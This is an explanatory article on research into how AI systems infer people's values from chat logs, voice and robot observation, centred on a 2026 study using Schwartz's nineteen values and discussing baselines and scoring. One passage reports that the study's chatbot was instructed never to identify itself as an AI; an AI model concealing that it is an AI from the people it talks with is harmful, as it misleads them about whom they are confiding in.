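# Extending research on human-AI value alignment to voice, robots and multimodal assistants

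## Values, and how a chatbot infers them from text

Human-AI value alignment is the agreement between how an AI system behaves and what people value. Some researchers study whether systems respect moral principles that most people share. Others study whether a system can work out what matters to a particular person, act on that when it does something on her behalf, and explain how it reached its view of her. Most research on individuals has used text chat, in which a person exchanges typed messages with a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more of it). Systems that hear, see or move get different evidence about a person, so findings from text chat may not apply to them.

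The starting point is *AI and My Values*, a January 2026 study in which Yun, Su and Wang showed 20 people what AI systems had inferred about their values from their chat logs and asked them to judge the result. They called on other researchers to try the same with voice, robots and combined inputs. A strict definition of a value helps explain what they did and what would have to change.

### Value, preference, belief, mood

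Suppose Ana owns a car but takes the bus to work. Choosing the bus over the car is a preference. She thinks buses pollute less per passenger, which is a belief and could be false. She is irritable this morning because the bus came late, but that mood will soon pass. Her choice of the bus may also reflect a value, the importance she places on protecting nature. If so, the same concern should show up in what she eats, how she votes and where she goes on holiday.

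She may also not hold that value. She might take the bus because parking is expensive or because driving frightens her. The bus ride looks the same whether or not she holds the value, and most of the difficulties discussed below come from that.

Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, likewise define basic values as "trans-situational goals" that vary in importance and guide a person's life. A value has to hold across many situations, so a preference that lasts a single morning doesn't qualify. Values are harder to separate from beliefs than the bus example suggests. In *Understanding values*, Schwartz himself describes values as a special kind of belief that stirs emotion when activated. Yun and her co-authors keep the terms apart, treating a value as what someone deems important and a belief as what she views as true. Their convention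 is more useful for judging an AI system, because two neighbours can agree on every fact about buses and still care about different things.

### Schwartz's nineteen values

Checking a machine's guess about someone's values requires a list of values and a way to measure them. The list in the 2026 study comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who proposed ten basic values in 1992. He and his colleagues split them into nineteen in 2012 because several of the ten combined things that behave differently. Security, for example, included both concern for the stability of society and concern for one's own safety. In a study in Italy, Spain and Germany, the first strongly predicted whether people thought immigration had bad consequences, and the second did not predict it.

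| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction in thought; self-direction in action; stimulation (excitement and novelty); hedonism (pleasure) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement; power over people; power through resources; face (protecting one's public image) |
| Conservation | Personal security; societal security; tradition; conformity to rules; interpersonal conformity (not upsetting others); humility |
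| Self-transcendence | Caring for people close to one; being dependable for them; concern for justice for everyone; protecting nature; tolerance |

A few of these values overlap two groups. Hedonism, for instance, has elements of both openness and self-enhancement. The table lists it under openness, as *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults* does.

The nineteen values form a circle in which neighbours share a motive and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Someone who defies an authority acts on self-direction and gets some stimulation, but sacrifices conformity. Schwartz (2022) writes that people everywhere face conflicts between openness and conservation and between their own interests and other people's. Nearly everyone values security to some degree, so we can distinguish people better by how much they will give up for it than by whether they value it.

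The Revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR) measures this without asking people directly what they value. It describes another person in 57 short sentences, three for each value, such as "It is important to her to care for nature". Respondents rate how much that person resembles them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). A 2 means "not like me" and a 5 means "like me", which matters for the errors below.

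To score a value, the researcher averages the respondent's three answers for it, then subtracts their average over all 57 items, since some people tick high numbers for everything. If Ana's three answers on nature average 5.3 and her overall average is 4.3, her score for nature is +1.0. If her neighbour also averages 5.3 on nature but 5.5 overall, his score is −0.2, which means that nature matters to him, but slightly less than his other values do on average.

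Schwartz and colleagues tested the nineteen-value version of the theory on 6,059 people in ten countries and found statistical support for treating the values as distinct. However, *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* notes that attempts to validate the theory in Chinese samples have given inconsistent results. The theory is still a far better basis for judging how well a chatbot has inferred a person's values than asking the chatbot whether it feels it knows that person.

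### Value inference, and why watching is not enough

Value inference means estimating what a person holds important from what they say or do. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) divides the task into three steps: identifying which values matter in the setting, estimating how each person ranks them, and, where a decision affects a group, combining the individual rankings into one. A personal assistant mostly faces the second step. In the 2026 study, the list of values was fixed in advance and there were no group rankings to combine, so the only task was estimating one person's priorities.

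Liscio and colleagues argue that a machine learning system cannot infer values from behaviour alone, even with plenty of data. Values are mostly implicit, and people rarely reason about them as they act, so an action doesn't show which value motivated it. Ana's bus ride could reflect thrift or fear as easily as concern for the environment. Priorities also shift with context. A person may generally put freedom above safety but reverse the order in a pandemic, so a system that observed that person only in 2019 would have learned a real pattern but drawn the wrong conclusion about 2020.

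A more technical version of this problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, a method that computes which goals would make someone's actions sensible. Using it requires an assumption about how well the person pursues her goals, and critics object that nobody can estimate both the goals and the competence from the same actions. Suppose Ana pays for a gym and never goes. Her attendance record would be the same whether she doesn't care about her health or cares but is bad at getting out of the house.

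Asking people directly also has defects. Questionnaires, the yardstick here, pose hypothetical questions, and the answers may not match real life. Liscio and colleagues recommend inferring values from people's actions together with the reasons they give for them, then showing each person the inference so she can reflect and object. Theirs is a position paper, with no experiment showing that this approach works better. But their argument explains why chat looked like a good place to start, since people in a chat report what they did and often say why without being asked.

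### A month with Day

Yun and her co-authors recruited 20 people through their own networks. Each talked with a chatbot called Day for about a month, with a minimum of eight five-minute sessions. On average, people sent 159 messages and spent 3.3 hours chatting, well above the minimum, with 24 days between their first and last chats. They talked about rodeos, recipes, burnout and PhD guilt.

Day's replies came from Claude Sonnet 4, a model Anthropic released in 2025. Its instructions were to be a good friend, stay curious, keep replies to a few sentences, and never identify itself as an AI. They did not mention values, which the researchers considered important because they wanted values to emerge from ordinary talk. But according to the appendix, at the start of each session another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the person's earlier messages and wrote Day a strategy for the conversation.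 One of the two prompts for this covered the person's "core motivations, fears, values", so some of Day's curiosity was guided, even though its tone was casual.

Participants also filled in the 57-item questionnaire and wrote three questions they would use to vet a new friend. They then sat for an interview of about two hours (90 minutes according to one passage of the paper), which used three probes.

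For the first probe, extraction, Gemini 2.5 Pro had identified topics in each person's chats and mapped them under six headings: people, lifestyle, leisure, work, education and culture. It found 2,207 topics, around 110 per person. Participants could click on a topic to read the messages behind it and the system's reasoning.

The second probe was a persona test, in which a system answers as the user would. The authors call this "embodiment", a word better kept for machines with bodies. Each participant read four unlabelled answers to each of five questions. Two questions were general (one on wealth, one on community against individual freedom), and three were the participant's own vetting questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a faster model, wrote all four answers. It based one on the participant's chat history, one only on their questionnaire scores and one on random scores, and it wrote the fourth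 to oppose their views. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 6 for how much it was like them.

For the third probe, explanation, Gemini 2.5 Pro had filled in the questionnaire as if it were the participant, giving a score, a reason and supporting messages for every item. The participant compared unlabelled charts of the two value profiles, picked the better one, and then read Gemini's reasons.

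It is easy to misreport this division of labour. Claude made conversation. The inferences about values, good and bad, are Gemini's.

### What the participants and the numbers said

At the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, but only 7 agreed that AI can have them. The 13 had not necessarily changed their minds during the study. They were reporting perceived alignment, which is how well a person thinks a system understands or represents her values, whether or not it does. Yun and her colleagues state that they studied perception and that the participants' judgments do not verify the model's accuracy.

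The comparison with the questionnaire is a better measure of accuracy. Gemini's score matched the participant's own answer exactly on 30.1% of items and came within one point on 63.6%. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, since two dice land within one point of each other 44% of the time. Across the nineteen values, the two profiles correlated at about .58, where 1 means the same rank order and 0 means no relation. The authors call this moderate, which seems right, since Gemini's scores clearly reflected something about these people but would clearly have been wrong about much of what matters to them.

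Gemini tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition and power. The authors suspect that the model inherited a tilt towards openness from its training data. Limited discussion of culture may also have contributed. Culture supplied only 6.3% of the topics, the smallest share of the six headings, and a model has little evidence of how much a person values tradition if she never mentions her family's customs.

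Fifteen of 20 participants (75%) preferred the chart based on their own survey answers, and the other five chose Gemini's. Some of those five gave reasons to doubt their survey answers. One realised she had misread several questions, and another said that Koreans tend to mark the middle of a scale and that Gemini's bolder chart was closer to the truth.

The answers from chat history scored high on the persona test, but a closer look at the averages makes that result somewhat less impressive.

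| Source of the answer | Wealth | Community or freedom | Own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat history | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| Questionnaire scores only | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random scores | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Opposite of the user | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

Answers built on random values scored about 3.5, apparently because they were pleasant and vague enough to suit anyone. Answers based on knowledge of the person scored between 1.1 and 1.6 points higher. Those built from nineteen numbers from a questionnaire were rated nearly as high as those built from a month of conversation, and very slightly higher on the wealth question. The chats mainly added personal detail. One participant said that mentions of her fear of heights and her liking for national parks made an answer "feel personal". The rating deliberately combined the position taken with the manner of speaking, so an answer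 could score well by matching someone's tone while getting her values wrong.

If people trust a persona because it uses someone's typing habits, they might trust it more if it also had a familiar voice. This makes the effect more important once a system can speak.

### Silence and a kebab

The averages hide how the inference goes wrong, and the individual cases are more instructive.

One questionnaire item says that it is important to the person that their country is secure and stable. P6, a PhD student, rated it 5. Gemini rated it 2, on the grounds that this was "not really something I think about". The subject had never come up in P6's chats with Day, and Gemini treated its absence as evidence that he didn't care about it. P6 then half agreed with Gemini, which is a problem for explanations. The prompt encouraged this mistake because it required a score from 1 to 6 and a confidence level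 for every item, with no option for "no evidence".

A chatbot can still match a person's answer on a topic they never discussed. Another participant, P3, had never discussed national security either, but Gemini drew on his strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school, and gave the item a 5. P3 had also given it a 5, and he was impressed that the model had not gone as high as 6. It is hard to tell from one case whether such a guess reflects insight or luck. But Gemini was right about one participant and wrong about another on the same item, though neither had discussed the topic.

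The opposite failure is to read too much into real evidence. P1 had answered 5 to the statement that it is important to be wealthy. Gemini answered 2, and its evidence included his having eaten a cheap but good kebab for lunch. P1 laughed and called it "super forced". Gemini had treated a small preference on one day as a lasting view of money, but plenty of people who want to be rich also like cheap kebabs.

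A third confusion, between a value and a mood, is harder to spot because the evidence looks strong. P10 had described existing "as if I'm embarrassed to exist". Gemini concluded, with 95% confidence, that avoiding shame was very important to her and scored it 6. She had scored it 3, and said that she doesn't much care what others think of her. The authors warn that a system used during exam stress or a spell of social anxiety may record that state as a trait in the user's profile, and that the user may come to believe the profile.

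The three mistakes are to treat a gap in the record, a preference or a feeling as a value. None of them depends on text, and a microphone or a camera records far more evidence of moods and everyday preferences, such as what someone eats for lunch, than text does.

### Twenty people in their twenties

The sample limits how far these results generalize. The participants were 20 to 29 years old, with an average age just under 23, and were comfortable with technology. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts and those people's contacts. The group was culturally varied, with fifteen identities reported, but it included no pensioners and few people with settled lives. Many were changing country, degree or job. The researchers think they probably missed people with traditional or security-minded values, the values Gemini handled poorly. A sample with more such people might well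 have produced worse agreement.

The percentages are also coarse, because each of the 20 participants accounts for five points. Two or three different choices would have moved the 75% by 10 to 15 points. Yun and her colleagues ask readers to treat their statistics as describing only this group. Because the models date from 2025, they also suggest repeating the exercise every year or two with current ones. That would be the only way to know whether the kebab was peculiar to one model or a recurring problem with the method.

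### From text to everything else

Before the chats began, the researchers asked each participant whether reading a stranger's private messages would be enough to know that person well. Eight said yes, four said no and eight said it depends. P15, who said yes, still thought a reader would miss "body language and tone".

Other modalities (kinds of input or output, such as sound, images or movement) might fill this gap. Yun and her co-authors describe their method as "modality-agnostic". A researcher swaps in a new source of data and a suitable baseline (an independent measure of the person's values to compare the inference with), adapts the three probes, and reruns the study. The paper gives an invented example for each kind of system.

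A voice assistant might detect an unusually long pause before a user answers a question that touches on religion, and infer that the topic is sensitive for them. A speech language model could in principle detect such a pause because it takes in sound directly, not only a transcript.

A robot might observe that the head of the household often goes golfing at weekends instead of staying with the family, and draw conclusions about family values. Such robots increasingly run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and instructions into movements.

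The system might combine a person's heart rate with things it overheard in different places. A multimodal assistant, which combines several kinds of input such as speech, camera images and screen contents, is the product most likely to attempt something similar.

The paper offers these as illustrations of the data, and a footnote says that its own study covers only text chatbots. The examples support only uncertain inferences about values. The pause before the answer on religion could reflect piety, doubt or a bad connection. The golfer may be entertaining the client whose business pays for the house. A robot that watches him load the clubs into the car observes only the action. In a chat, he might also have given his reason, and Liscio and colleagues say value inference needs both.

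## Choosing the data and the baseline

Before switching on the golfer's robot, a researcher who wants to check what it learns about him has to decide how to record what he says and does, what baseline to check the robot's guesses against, and how to test whether the camera and microphone improve those guesses over a transcript alone. She can't fix most mistakes in these choices after the recordings are made.

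### What to record

Yun and colleagues ask for data in which people mention or show their actions, feelings and decisions as they come up, rather than describe themselves in the abstract. They used a month of small talk with a chatbot, and a robot study might use a month of breakfasts. They also advise matching the data to the values most likely to surface in it. Data recorded in a kitchen, for example, will contain plenty of evidence about how someone treats his family but almost none about whether he wants his country to be stable.

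So it makes sense to mark beforehand which questionnaire items the recordings could plausibly provide evidence about. The system should also be free to answer "no evidence". The researcher then reports how many items it answered and how accurate those answers were, because accuracy alone would make a system that answers only the easy items look better than it is.

The researcher also needs to record people's reasons, and the simplest way is to ask. A short question in the evening, such as "What made you go out this afternoon?", can supply the reason, which the camera doesn't record. She has to decide whether to give the answer to the system or keep it for checking. Either is fine as long as she does the same in every condition.

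### The questionnaire as a baseline

A survey is the easiest baseline to defend because other people have already tested it. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) examined the 57-item questionnaire with 53,472 people and 32 language versions. One of their checks was Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely people's answers to items on the same value correlate, with a maximum of 1. They accepted anything above .60, a fairly lenient threshold, because each value has only three items. Fifteen of the nineteen values exceeded it in at least 41 of the 49 groups. Achievement exceeded it in 27, personal security in 16 and humility in 4.

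If people's own three answers on humility barely correlate, no system can be expected to match the result closely. Yet in the 2026 study, Gemini's answers matched the participants' best on humility and achievement. With 20 people that may be noise, but it is a reason to be cautious about a high score on a value that the questionnaire measures badly. Gemini's answers were about as consistent as the participants' (a median alpha of .78 against .72). That is weak evidence of accuracy, because a model that starts from one wrong assumption about a person will answer all three items consistently and get all three wrong.

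The answer scale has two options for saying that the person in the sentence is unlike the respondent and four for degrees of likeness. Schwartz and Cieciuch explain that people tend to think it desirable to find values important, so the scale needs finer steps at the upper end. Some one-point errors are therefore worse than others. If Ana answered 2 and the system answers 3, it has turned "not like me" into "a little like me", whereas answering 5 instead of 6 changes only the emphasis.

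Schwartz and Cieciuch found that most of the values in the questionnaire meant much the same thing in all 49 groups, with some problems for achievement and power. They did not find scalar invariance, the stricter property needed to compare average scores between countries. Researchers can therefore test whether a system gets the order of a person's values right, and whether it does so as well for Koreans as for Danes, but they can't conclude from average scores that Koreans care less about pleasure than Danes do.

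*The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* reports a newer check, on 9,590 people aged 11 to 60. The questionnaire worked overall, but humility was weak again (.47), as were face (.54) and dependability (.55), and some values appeared in different positions on the circle. Societal security ranked as the most important value, whereas caring for people close to oneself ranks first in the typical profile across the 49 groups. Translators, linguists and two psychology professors worked on the Chinese version, and it was translated back into English before Schwartz approved it. A voice assistant that paraphrases the items as it reads them aloud is no longer using the approved wording.

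*Personality Traits and Personal Values* (2015), a meta-analysis, found that traits and values are related, but not closely enough for one to stand in for the other. A personality test therefore can't replace a measure of values in research on voices and faces, even if "outgoing" seems easier to hear than "values tradition".

### Watching what people do

Because questionnaires record only what people say, Yun and her co-authors suggest observed behaviour as a possible baseline for robots, such as how someone divides resources or when they ask for help. This baseline is less reliable than it sounds.

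Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, found that stimulation and tradition relate strongly to the behaviours that express them. Hedonism, power, universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and self-direction relate moderately, while security, conformity, achievement and benevolence relate only marginally. This is probably because nearly everyone locks the front door and visits a sick parent, whatever their priorities, so these acts hardly distinguish one person from another. The weak relationships for security and benevolence are a problem for designers of home and care robots, where safety and kindness matter most.

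Bardi and Schwartz studied behaviours that ought to express a value. In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) studied behaviours that nobody had picked for that purpose, which is closer to what a robot would see. They asked 703 people how often in a year they did each of 209 everyday things. Four values showed a clear pattern in the answers: independent thought, stimulation, tradition and protecting nature. Six showed a faint one. For instance, people who valued power over others reported slightly less ironing and bed-making. The remaining nine showed no noticeable pattern.

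Those nine blanks don't prove that the values have no effect on conduct, because the list contained very little about work or getting on with other people, which is where someone would show achievement or tolerance. But a camera in a living room would also capture very little of that behavior.

A clear pattern across hundreds of people may not help in understanding one person, because the same act can serve different values, as with Ana's bus ride. Skimina and her colleagues note that when opposite values can lead to the same act, the links cancel out and the act correlates with neither. People also do many things because they have to. In the second part of the study, participants said that other people or circumstances had imposed about three in ten of their activities. The researchers excluded these, assuming they don't reflect a person's true values. A camera records imposed activities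 along with chosen ones, and can't distinguish between them.

Giving people a staged choice avoids some of these problems. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* used nine items in which people chose among three ways of allotting points to themselves and a stranger. Everyone faces the same options, so a difference between two people is easier to interpret than a difference between two kitchens. However, the exercise covers only how people weigh their own interests against those of others, and leaves out tradition, pleasure and most of the other values on the list.

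### A scale made for the job

Suppose Ana's father is 82 and needs help with washing and dressing. The general questionnaire has three items on the freedom to determine one's own actions. None of them covers whether he would rather spend ten minutes buttoning his own shirt than have a carer do it in one. Liscio and colleagues argue that general lists of values are not specific enough for practical applications like this. Yun and her colleagues allow for scales made for a particular field, and give as examples scales of reproductive autonomy in healthcare and inventories of professional ethics.

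A new scale for care work would not have a study of 49 cultural groups to support it. The people who wrote it would also determine which values it could detect. Liscio and colleagues concede that in their own method for finding the values relevant to a setting, a small group of experts identified the values and the people affected contributed only passively. If managers wrote a care scale, it might have four items on falls and none on being left in peace.

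Someone writing items for one setting can also easily record a preference instead of a value. "He wants to wash before breakfast" is only a preference. "He wants to decide when he washes" reflects a value, so he should also want to decide when he goes to bed and who has a key to his flat.

For most studies, the general questionnaire is the best main baseline, with a short field scale added for the decisions the system will make. Behaviour is better as a secondary baseline, because it is the weakest measure of values and is also the evidence from which a robot guesses them. If the researcher uses the same month of behaviour as both evidence and baseline, she is comparing the robot's guess with the data it was based on.

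### When answers and conduct disagree

Ana's father rates the importance of deciding for himself at 6 on the questionnaire, but the robot's log records his carer choosing his clothes, his lunch and the television channel. His hands may hurt, or he may like the carer and value avoiding a fuss. He may have answered the questionnaire with the values he held at 60, or the log may be wrong because he laid the clothes out the night before. Averaging the two sources would give him a middling score for independence, which fits none of these explanations.

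Liscio and colleagues illustrate an alternative with an imaginary citizen, Amber, whose inferred values look out of line. Her software agent checks whether the list of values omits something she cares about and whether it has misread her behaviour, then asks her why she made a specific choice. A study can do the same whenever the gap between the two scores exceeds a threshold the researchers set in advance, say two points. "On Tuesday you wore the blue shirt. How did that come about?" will get a better answer than "How important is independence to you?" The researchers should keep both original scores and record the explanation beside them.

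Sometimes two scores differ and neither is wrong. One participant in the 2026 study had rated caring for nature a 5, and Gemini gave it a 2. She thought Gemini's score was fair, because she cares about nature a lot but doesn't do much about it.

Whether stated values or conduct should count more depends on the system's job. Conduct is the better target for a system that predicts what someone will do. A system that acts on a person's behalf should give more weight to what she says she values, because otherwise it will serve all her habits, including the ones she wants to break. For example, a shopping assistant that relied on conduct would keep ordering cigarettes for a smoker who says that health matters to him.

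People can flatter themselves on questionnaires, as one participant admitted when he said that "you make yourself feel better". Researchers can sometimes find out which of his answers were flattery by asking a follow-up question, but not by looking at his shopping list. They have to choose the baseline before they see the results. Otherwise they will be tempted to pick whichever one makes the system look good.

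### The same material in three forms

Even if the robot guesses well, the camera may not have helped, because the father also talks and the model might have done as well from his words alone. A matched-input comparison tests this by giving one model the same moment in different forms.

| Version | What the model receives when he turns down help |
|---|---|
| Text | "No, I can manage." |
| Text and description | The same words, with a note that he paused for four seconds, lowered his voice and looked at the stairs |
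| Recording | The sound or video of the moment itself |

The scores below are invented and measure agreement with his questionnaire, where 1 is perfect. If the model gets .40 from the text, .55 from the text with the description and .42 from the recording, then the pause and the glance contain useful information that the model fails to pick up from the recording. Better perception might help. If the scores are .40, .41 and .55, in the same order, the model is getting something from the recording that the description left out. If the model scores lower with the recording than with the plain text, it may be mishearing words or drawing bad conclusions from the sound.

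The second pattern looks like a success for audio, but it needs the most scrutiny. The model might have detected a tremor in his voice. It might also have classified him as old from his voice and associated old age with valuing security, which will be right often enough to raise the score. To test this, the researcher can have a younger actor speak the same words with the same pauses. If the inferred values change, the model was responding to the speaker's apparent age or some other quality of the voice.

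The model, the instructions and the stretch of material have to be the same throughout, and each version needs several runs because a model's answers vary between runs. The descriptions are the hard part, because a phrase like "hesitated, embarrassed" gives the model a conclusion that a human has already drawn, while "paused for four seconds" is an observation. Two people should write the descriptions independently, without having seen his questionnaire.

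Because the words stay fixed, this comparison can't show whether people reveal more to a machine when they talk than when they type. Testing that would require assigning some people to talk and others to type.

### Scoring the guesses

The scores above need a definition, and the obvious definitions are misleading. Suppose a person answers six items and two models predict the answers.

| | Answers | Exact | Within one point | Kappa |
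|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 6, 5, 5, 2, 3, 3 | | | |
| Model A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0% | 67% | 0 |
| Model B | 5, 6, 4, 1, 3, 4 | 17% | 100% | .81 |

Exact agreement is the share of items on which the two answers are identical. It counts small and large differences equally as misses, so Model B scores 17%, which is what rolling a die would score on average.

Counting answers within one point as agreement is too lenient. Model A has learned nothing about this person and still scores 67%. Uniform random guessing scores 44% if the person's answers are spread evenly, because 16 of the 36 possible pairs of guess and answer are within one point of each other. It scores 50% if the person never answers 1 or 6. A model that always answers 4 would score 100% on someone whose answers all fall between 3 and 5. So 44% is too low a baseline, and the 2026 study's result of just under 64% within one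 point is hard to interpret without knowing what a constant guess would have scored.

Quadratic weighted kappa deals with this by asking how much better the model does than its own answers would do in shuffled order. It squares each gap, so that being two points out counts four times as much as being one point out. Then it compares the average squared gap with the average over every possible pairing of the person's answers with the model's:

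kappa = 1 − (average squared gap observed ÷ average squared gap over all pairings)

Model A's squared gaps are 4, 1, 1, 4, 1 and 1, which average 2. Its six answers are identical, so shuffling them changes nothing. The average over all pairings is therefore also 2, and kappa is 1 − 2/2 = 0. Model B's squared gaps are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.83. The average over all 36 pairings is 4.5, so kappa is 1 − 0.83/4.5, or about 0.81. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means agreement is worse than the average from shuffling the answers.

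Kappa can also mislead when a person's answers vary so little that there is almost nothing to predict. Suppose someone answers 5 five times and then 6, and a model predicts the same answers but puts the 6 one item too early. The model is exactly right on four items out of six and never more than a point out, yet kappa is −.20. This will happen on a scale where people rate most values highly, so researchers should report all three numbers.

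A constant offset also lowers kappa. A model that is one point too low on all six of the first person's answers gets .80, even though it has them in the right order. Subtracting each side's average from its scores before computing kappa removes this effect. The questionnaire's scoring rules use the same subtraction.

The result also depends on which answers the researcher compares. Comparing one person's answers across items tests whether the system ranks that person's priorities correctly, while comparing different people's answers on one value tests whether it can tell people apart. The first test is easier to pass than it looks. In the typical profile that Schwartz and Cieciuch report, caring for close people scores +0.79 after the subtraction, tradition −0.72 and power over people −1.40. A system that gave everybody this profile would probably agree moderately well with most people without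 using any information about them. On the second test, it would get a kappa of 0 for every value.

Any study should therefore also score the typical profile as a baseline. This is more important given Gemini's errors on self-direction, tradition and power, which all lean towards the typical profile. The model may have defaulted to that profile when it ran out of evidence.

### A bad week

After Ana's father slips on the stairs, he spends a fortnight double-checking the locks, asking the robot to stay close and talking about little but safety. The robot now has to distinguish between what Skimina and colleagues call a value trait, which is what matters to a person in general, and a value state, which is what matters to that person during a particular activity. Someone who values kindness highly responds more readily when a situation calls for it, but isn't kind on every occasion.

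The researchers measured states with a phone app that prompted 374 people in Poland at random moments, seven times a day for a week. Each time, participants reported what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes and how important each of nine values had been to them during that time. This reduces memory errors, but the answers are still self-reports, and the group was 79% female with an average age of 24. The researchers left out tradition because they assumed that people seldom pursue it in everyday life. A study of whether a system underrates tradition would have to include it and run long enough to cover a holiday or a family wedding.

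For a voice or robot study, the simplest way to do this is to give the questionnaire twice, several weeks apart, with a few such prompts in between, and have the system infer values from each week separately. If the system's score for security rises sharply after the fall but the father's answers to the second questionnaire haven't changed, the system has mistaken fright for a value. If his answers have also changed and remain that way months later, his values may really have changed.

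Asking people twice also shows how consistent their answers are. If the father's two questionnaires agree with a kappa of only .75, a system that reaches .70 is performing about as well as can be expected. More data won't always help, though. If exam stress lasts for the whole month of recording, only a measurement outside that month will reveal the error.

### Asking people whether the system got them right

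Perceived alignment needs its own measurement, because a fluent explanation can persuade people to accept a wrong guess, a risk Yun and colleagues acknowledge. Their participants gave the map of their chat topics an average of 3.95 out of 5 for representing their values, though Gemini matched fewer than a third of their questionnaire answers exactly. These figures don't contradict each other, since the map and the filled-in questionnaire are different things, but anyone who had collected only the map ratings would have greatly overestimated the alignment.

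Participants should complete the baseline before they see any of the system's inferences, which may otherwise influence their answers. They should then rate the inferred profile without an explanation, read the system's reasons and rate it again, so that researchers can measure how much the explanation added. In the 2026 study, what participants saw at each stage shaped how they judged the next. This made for good interviews, but it is hard to tell which stage persuaded participants.

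It also helps to show participants decoy profiles alongside their own. Yun and her colleagues also showed people each chart beside its opposite, but most people can reject their own opposite quickly. A profile from another participant of the same age and country would be harder to spot. If people rate the stranger's profile as nearly as much "like me" as their own, their ratings mostly measure how agreeable a profile sounds.

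With both measurements, the researcher can check whether the people who feel best understood are the ones whose values the system got right, though that would take more than twenty participants. If a larger study found no connection, a company could make its users feel better understood without improving any inferences, perhaps just by giving the system a warmer voice.

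## Inferring values from a voice

When Ana's father turns down help on the stairs, a chat log would contain only "No, I can manage." A microphone also picks up paralinguistic cues, the information in speech other than the words, such as tone, pace, hesitation, apparent age and accent. A human listener might hear pride in his voice, or pain. A machine could infer what matters to him from these cues only if they reach the language model, and most of them don't in one of the two common designs for voice assistants.

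### Transcribing first, or taking in the sound

In that design, a speech recogniser turns the sound into a transcript, which a language model then reads. The transcript keeps the words and gives the user a written record to check, but the speaker's tone doesn't reach the language model. Pauses are usually lost too, although a recogniser can preserve their length by attaching a time to each word.

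A speech language model processes sound directly, so it could in principle use a tremor or a sigh to infer someone's values. But when it gets those values wrong, the error is harder to trace, because there may be no transcript to show whether the problem was in recognizing the words, interpreting the tone or reasoning from them.

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, expresses the possible benefit of the sound as a formula:

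acoustic surplus = I(audio; answer) − I(transcript; answer)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the task is to name the topic of a news story, the transcript is enough and the surplus is close to zero. The surplus should be larger if the task is to detect sarcasm. Nobody seems to have measured it for values, and it may be small for people who explain their decisions aloud, since their reasons are already in the transcript.

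A model can also fail to use the information that a voice adds to the words. Billa tested four speech models from 2024 and 2025 on clips from the sitcom *Friends*, each expressing one of seven emotions. A pipeline given only the transcript got 51.8% right. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, given the sound, got 51.9%, and three models with openly available weights got between 30.2% and 43.6%. On sarcasm, where guessing scores about 50%, Gemini did gain from the sound, scoring 68.1% against the pipeline's 60.0%.

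Billa also paired each open model with a pipeline built on the same language model to see whether they made the same mistakes. When the speech model Ultravox and its pipeline both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time. Billa found the transcript emerging word for word inside Ultravox and another open model, Qwen2-Audio. Qwen2-Audio disagreed with its pipeline much more often, but this did not make it more accurate. According to Billa, *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) had already found that speech models rely on the transcript even when asked about emotion.

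Background noise made things worse for the speech models. With other voices babbling as loudly as the speaker, Gemini's accuracy at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative fell by 10.2 points, and the pipeline's fell by 2.6. This matters for a home assistant because kitchens are noisy. Newer models may do better, but calling a model a "speech language model" doesn't show that its guesses about values come from the voice. Showing that requires a matched-input comparison, in which the model gets the same moment as text and as sound.

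### From a sigh to a value

A system needs three steps to infer a person's values from her voice. It infers a feeling from the pitch, pace or pauses, then what she is concerned about from the feeling, and then what she holds important from the concern.

One recording shows how quickly inferring values from a voice becomes guesswork. In *AURAL*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash write short chains of reasoning about spoken remarks, then used them to train other speech models. In the recording, the speaker sighs heavily, then announces a promotion in a low, slow voice. Gemini interpreted this as reluctance and inferred that the speaker needed someone to acknowledge that a promotion can be a burden. Its reasoning stopped there, which was enough for a kind reply.

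A system would need a further step to infer a value from the sigh. The sigh could come from someone with a low score for achievement, or from someone with a high score who dreads leading a project that could fail. It could also come from a parent with a high score for caring for close people, who regrets losing evenings with the children.

Models are unreliable even at the first step, identifying the emotion. Wang and colleagues' versions of the speech model Qwen2.5-Omni identified the emotion in about 60% of the *Friends* clips after training on this kind of reasoning, up from 53%. The team also used Gemini 3.5 Flash to screen 33,242 recordings that already had an emotion label, and 54% passed. The rest failed because Gemini's label differed from the existing one or because of a structural problem.

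The labels also have problems. Koch, Harari and colleagues point out that most evidence linking speech and emotion comes from laboratories and concerns feelings that people acted or that listeners attributed to them. Their own study compared short smartphone recordings from daily life with what the speakers reported feeling at the time. This is a better test for an assistant, because an actor can sound sad without feeling sad.

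The second step depends mostly on words. A flat voice doesn't show whether the speaker is unhappy about the promotion, the commute or a headache, and often the only way to find out is to ask.

People disagree about the last step even when they have a written description, which gives them much more information than a sigh does. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two of twelve annotators read each of 1,000 short Russian texts about everyday situations, and each picked the most prominent of ten Schwartz values. The two chose the same value for 62.4% of the texts.

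If each of the three steps were right 60% of the time and the errors were independent, all three would be right about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). A system could still arrive at the correct value by accident, through two errors that cancel out or a lucky guess at the end, so researchers who want to know whether it reasons well have to check the steps as well as the final score.

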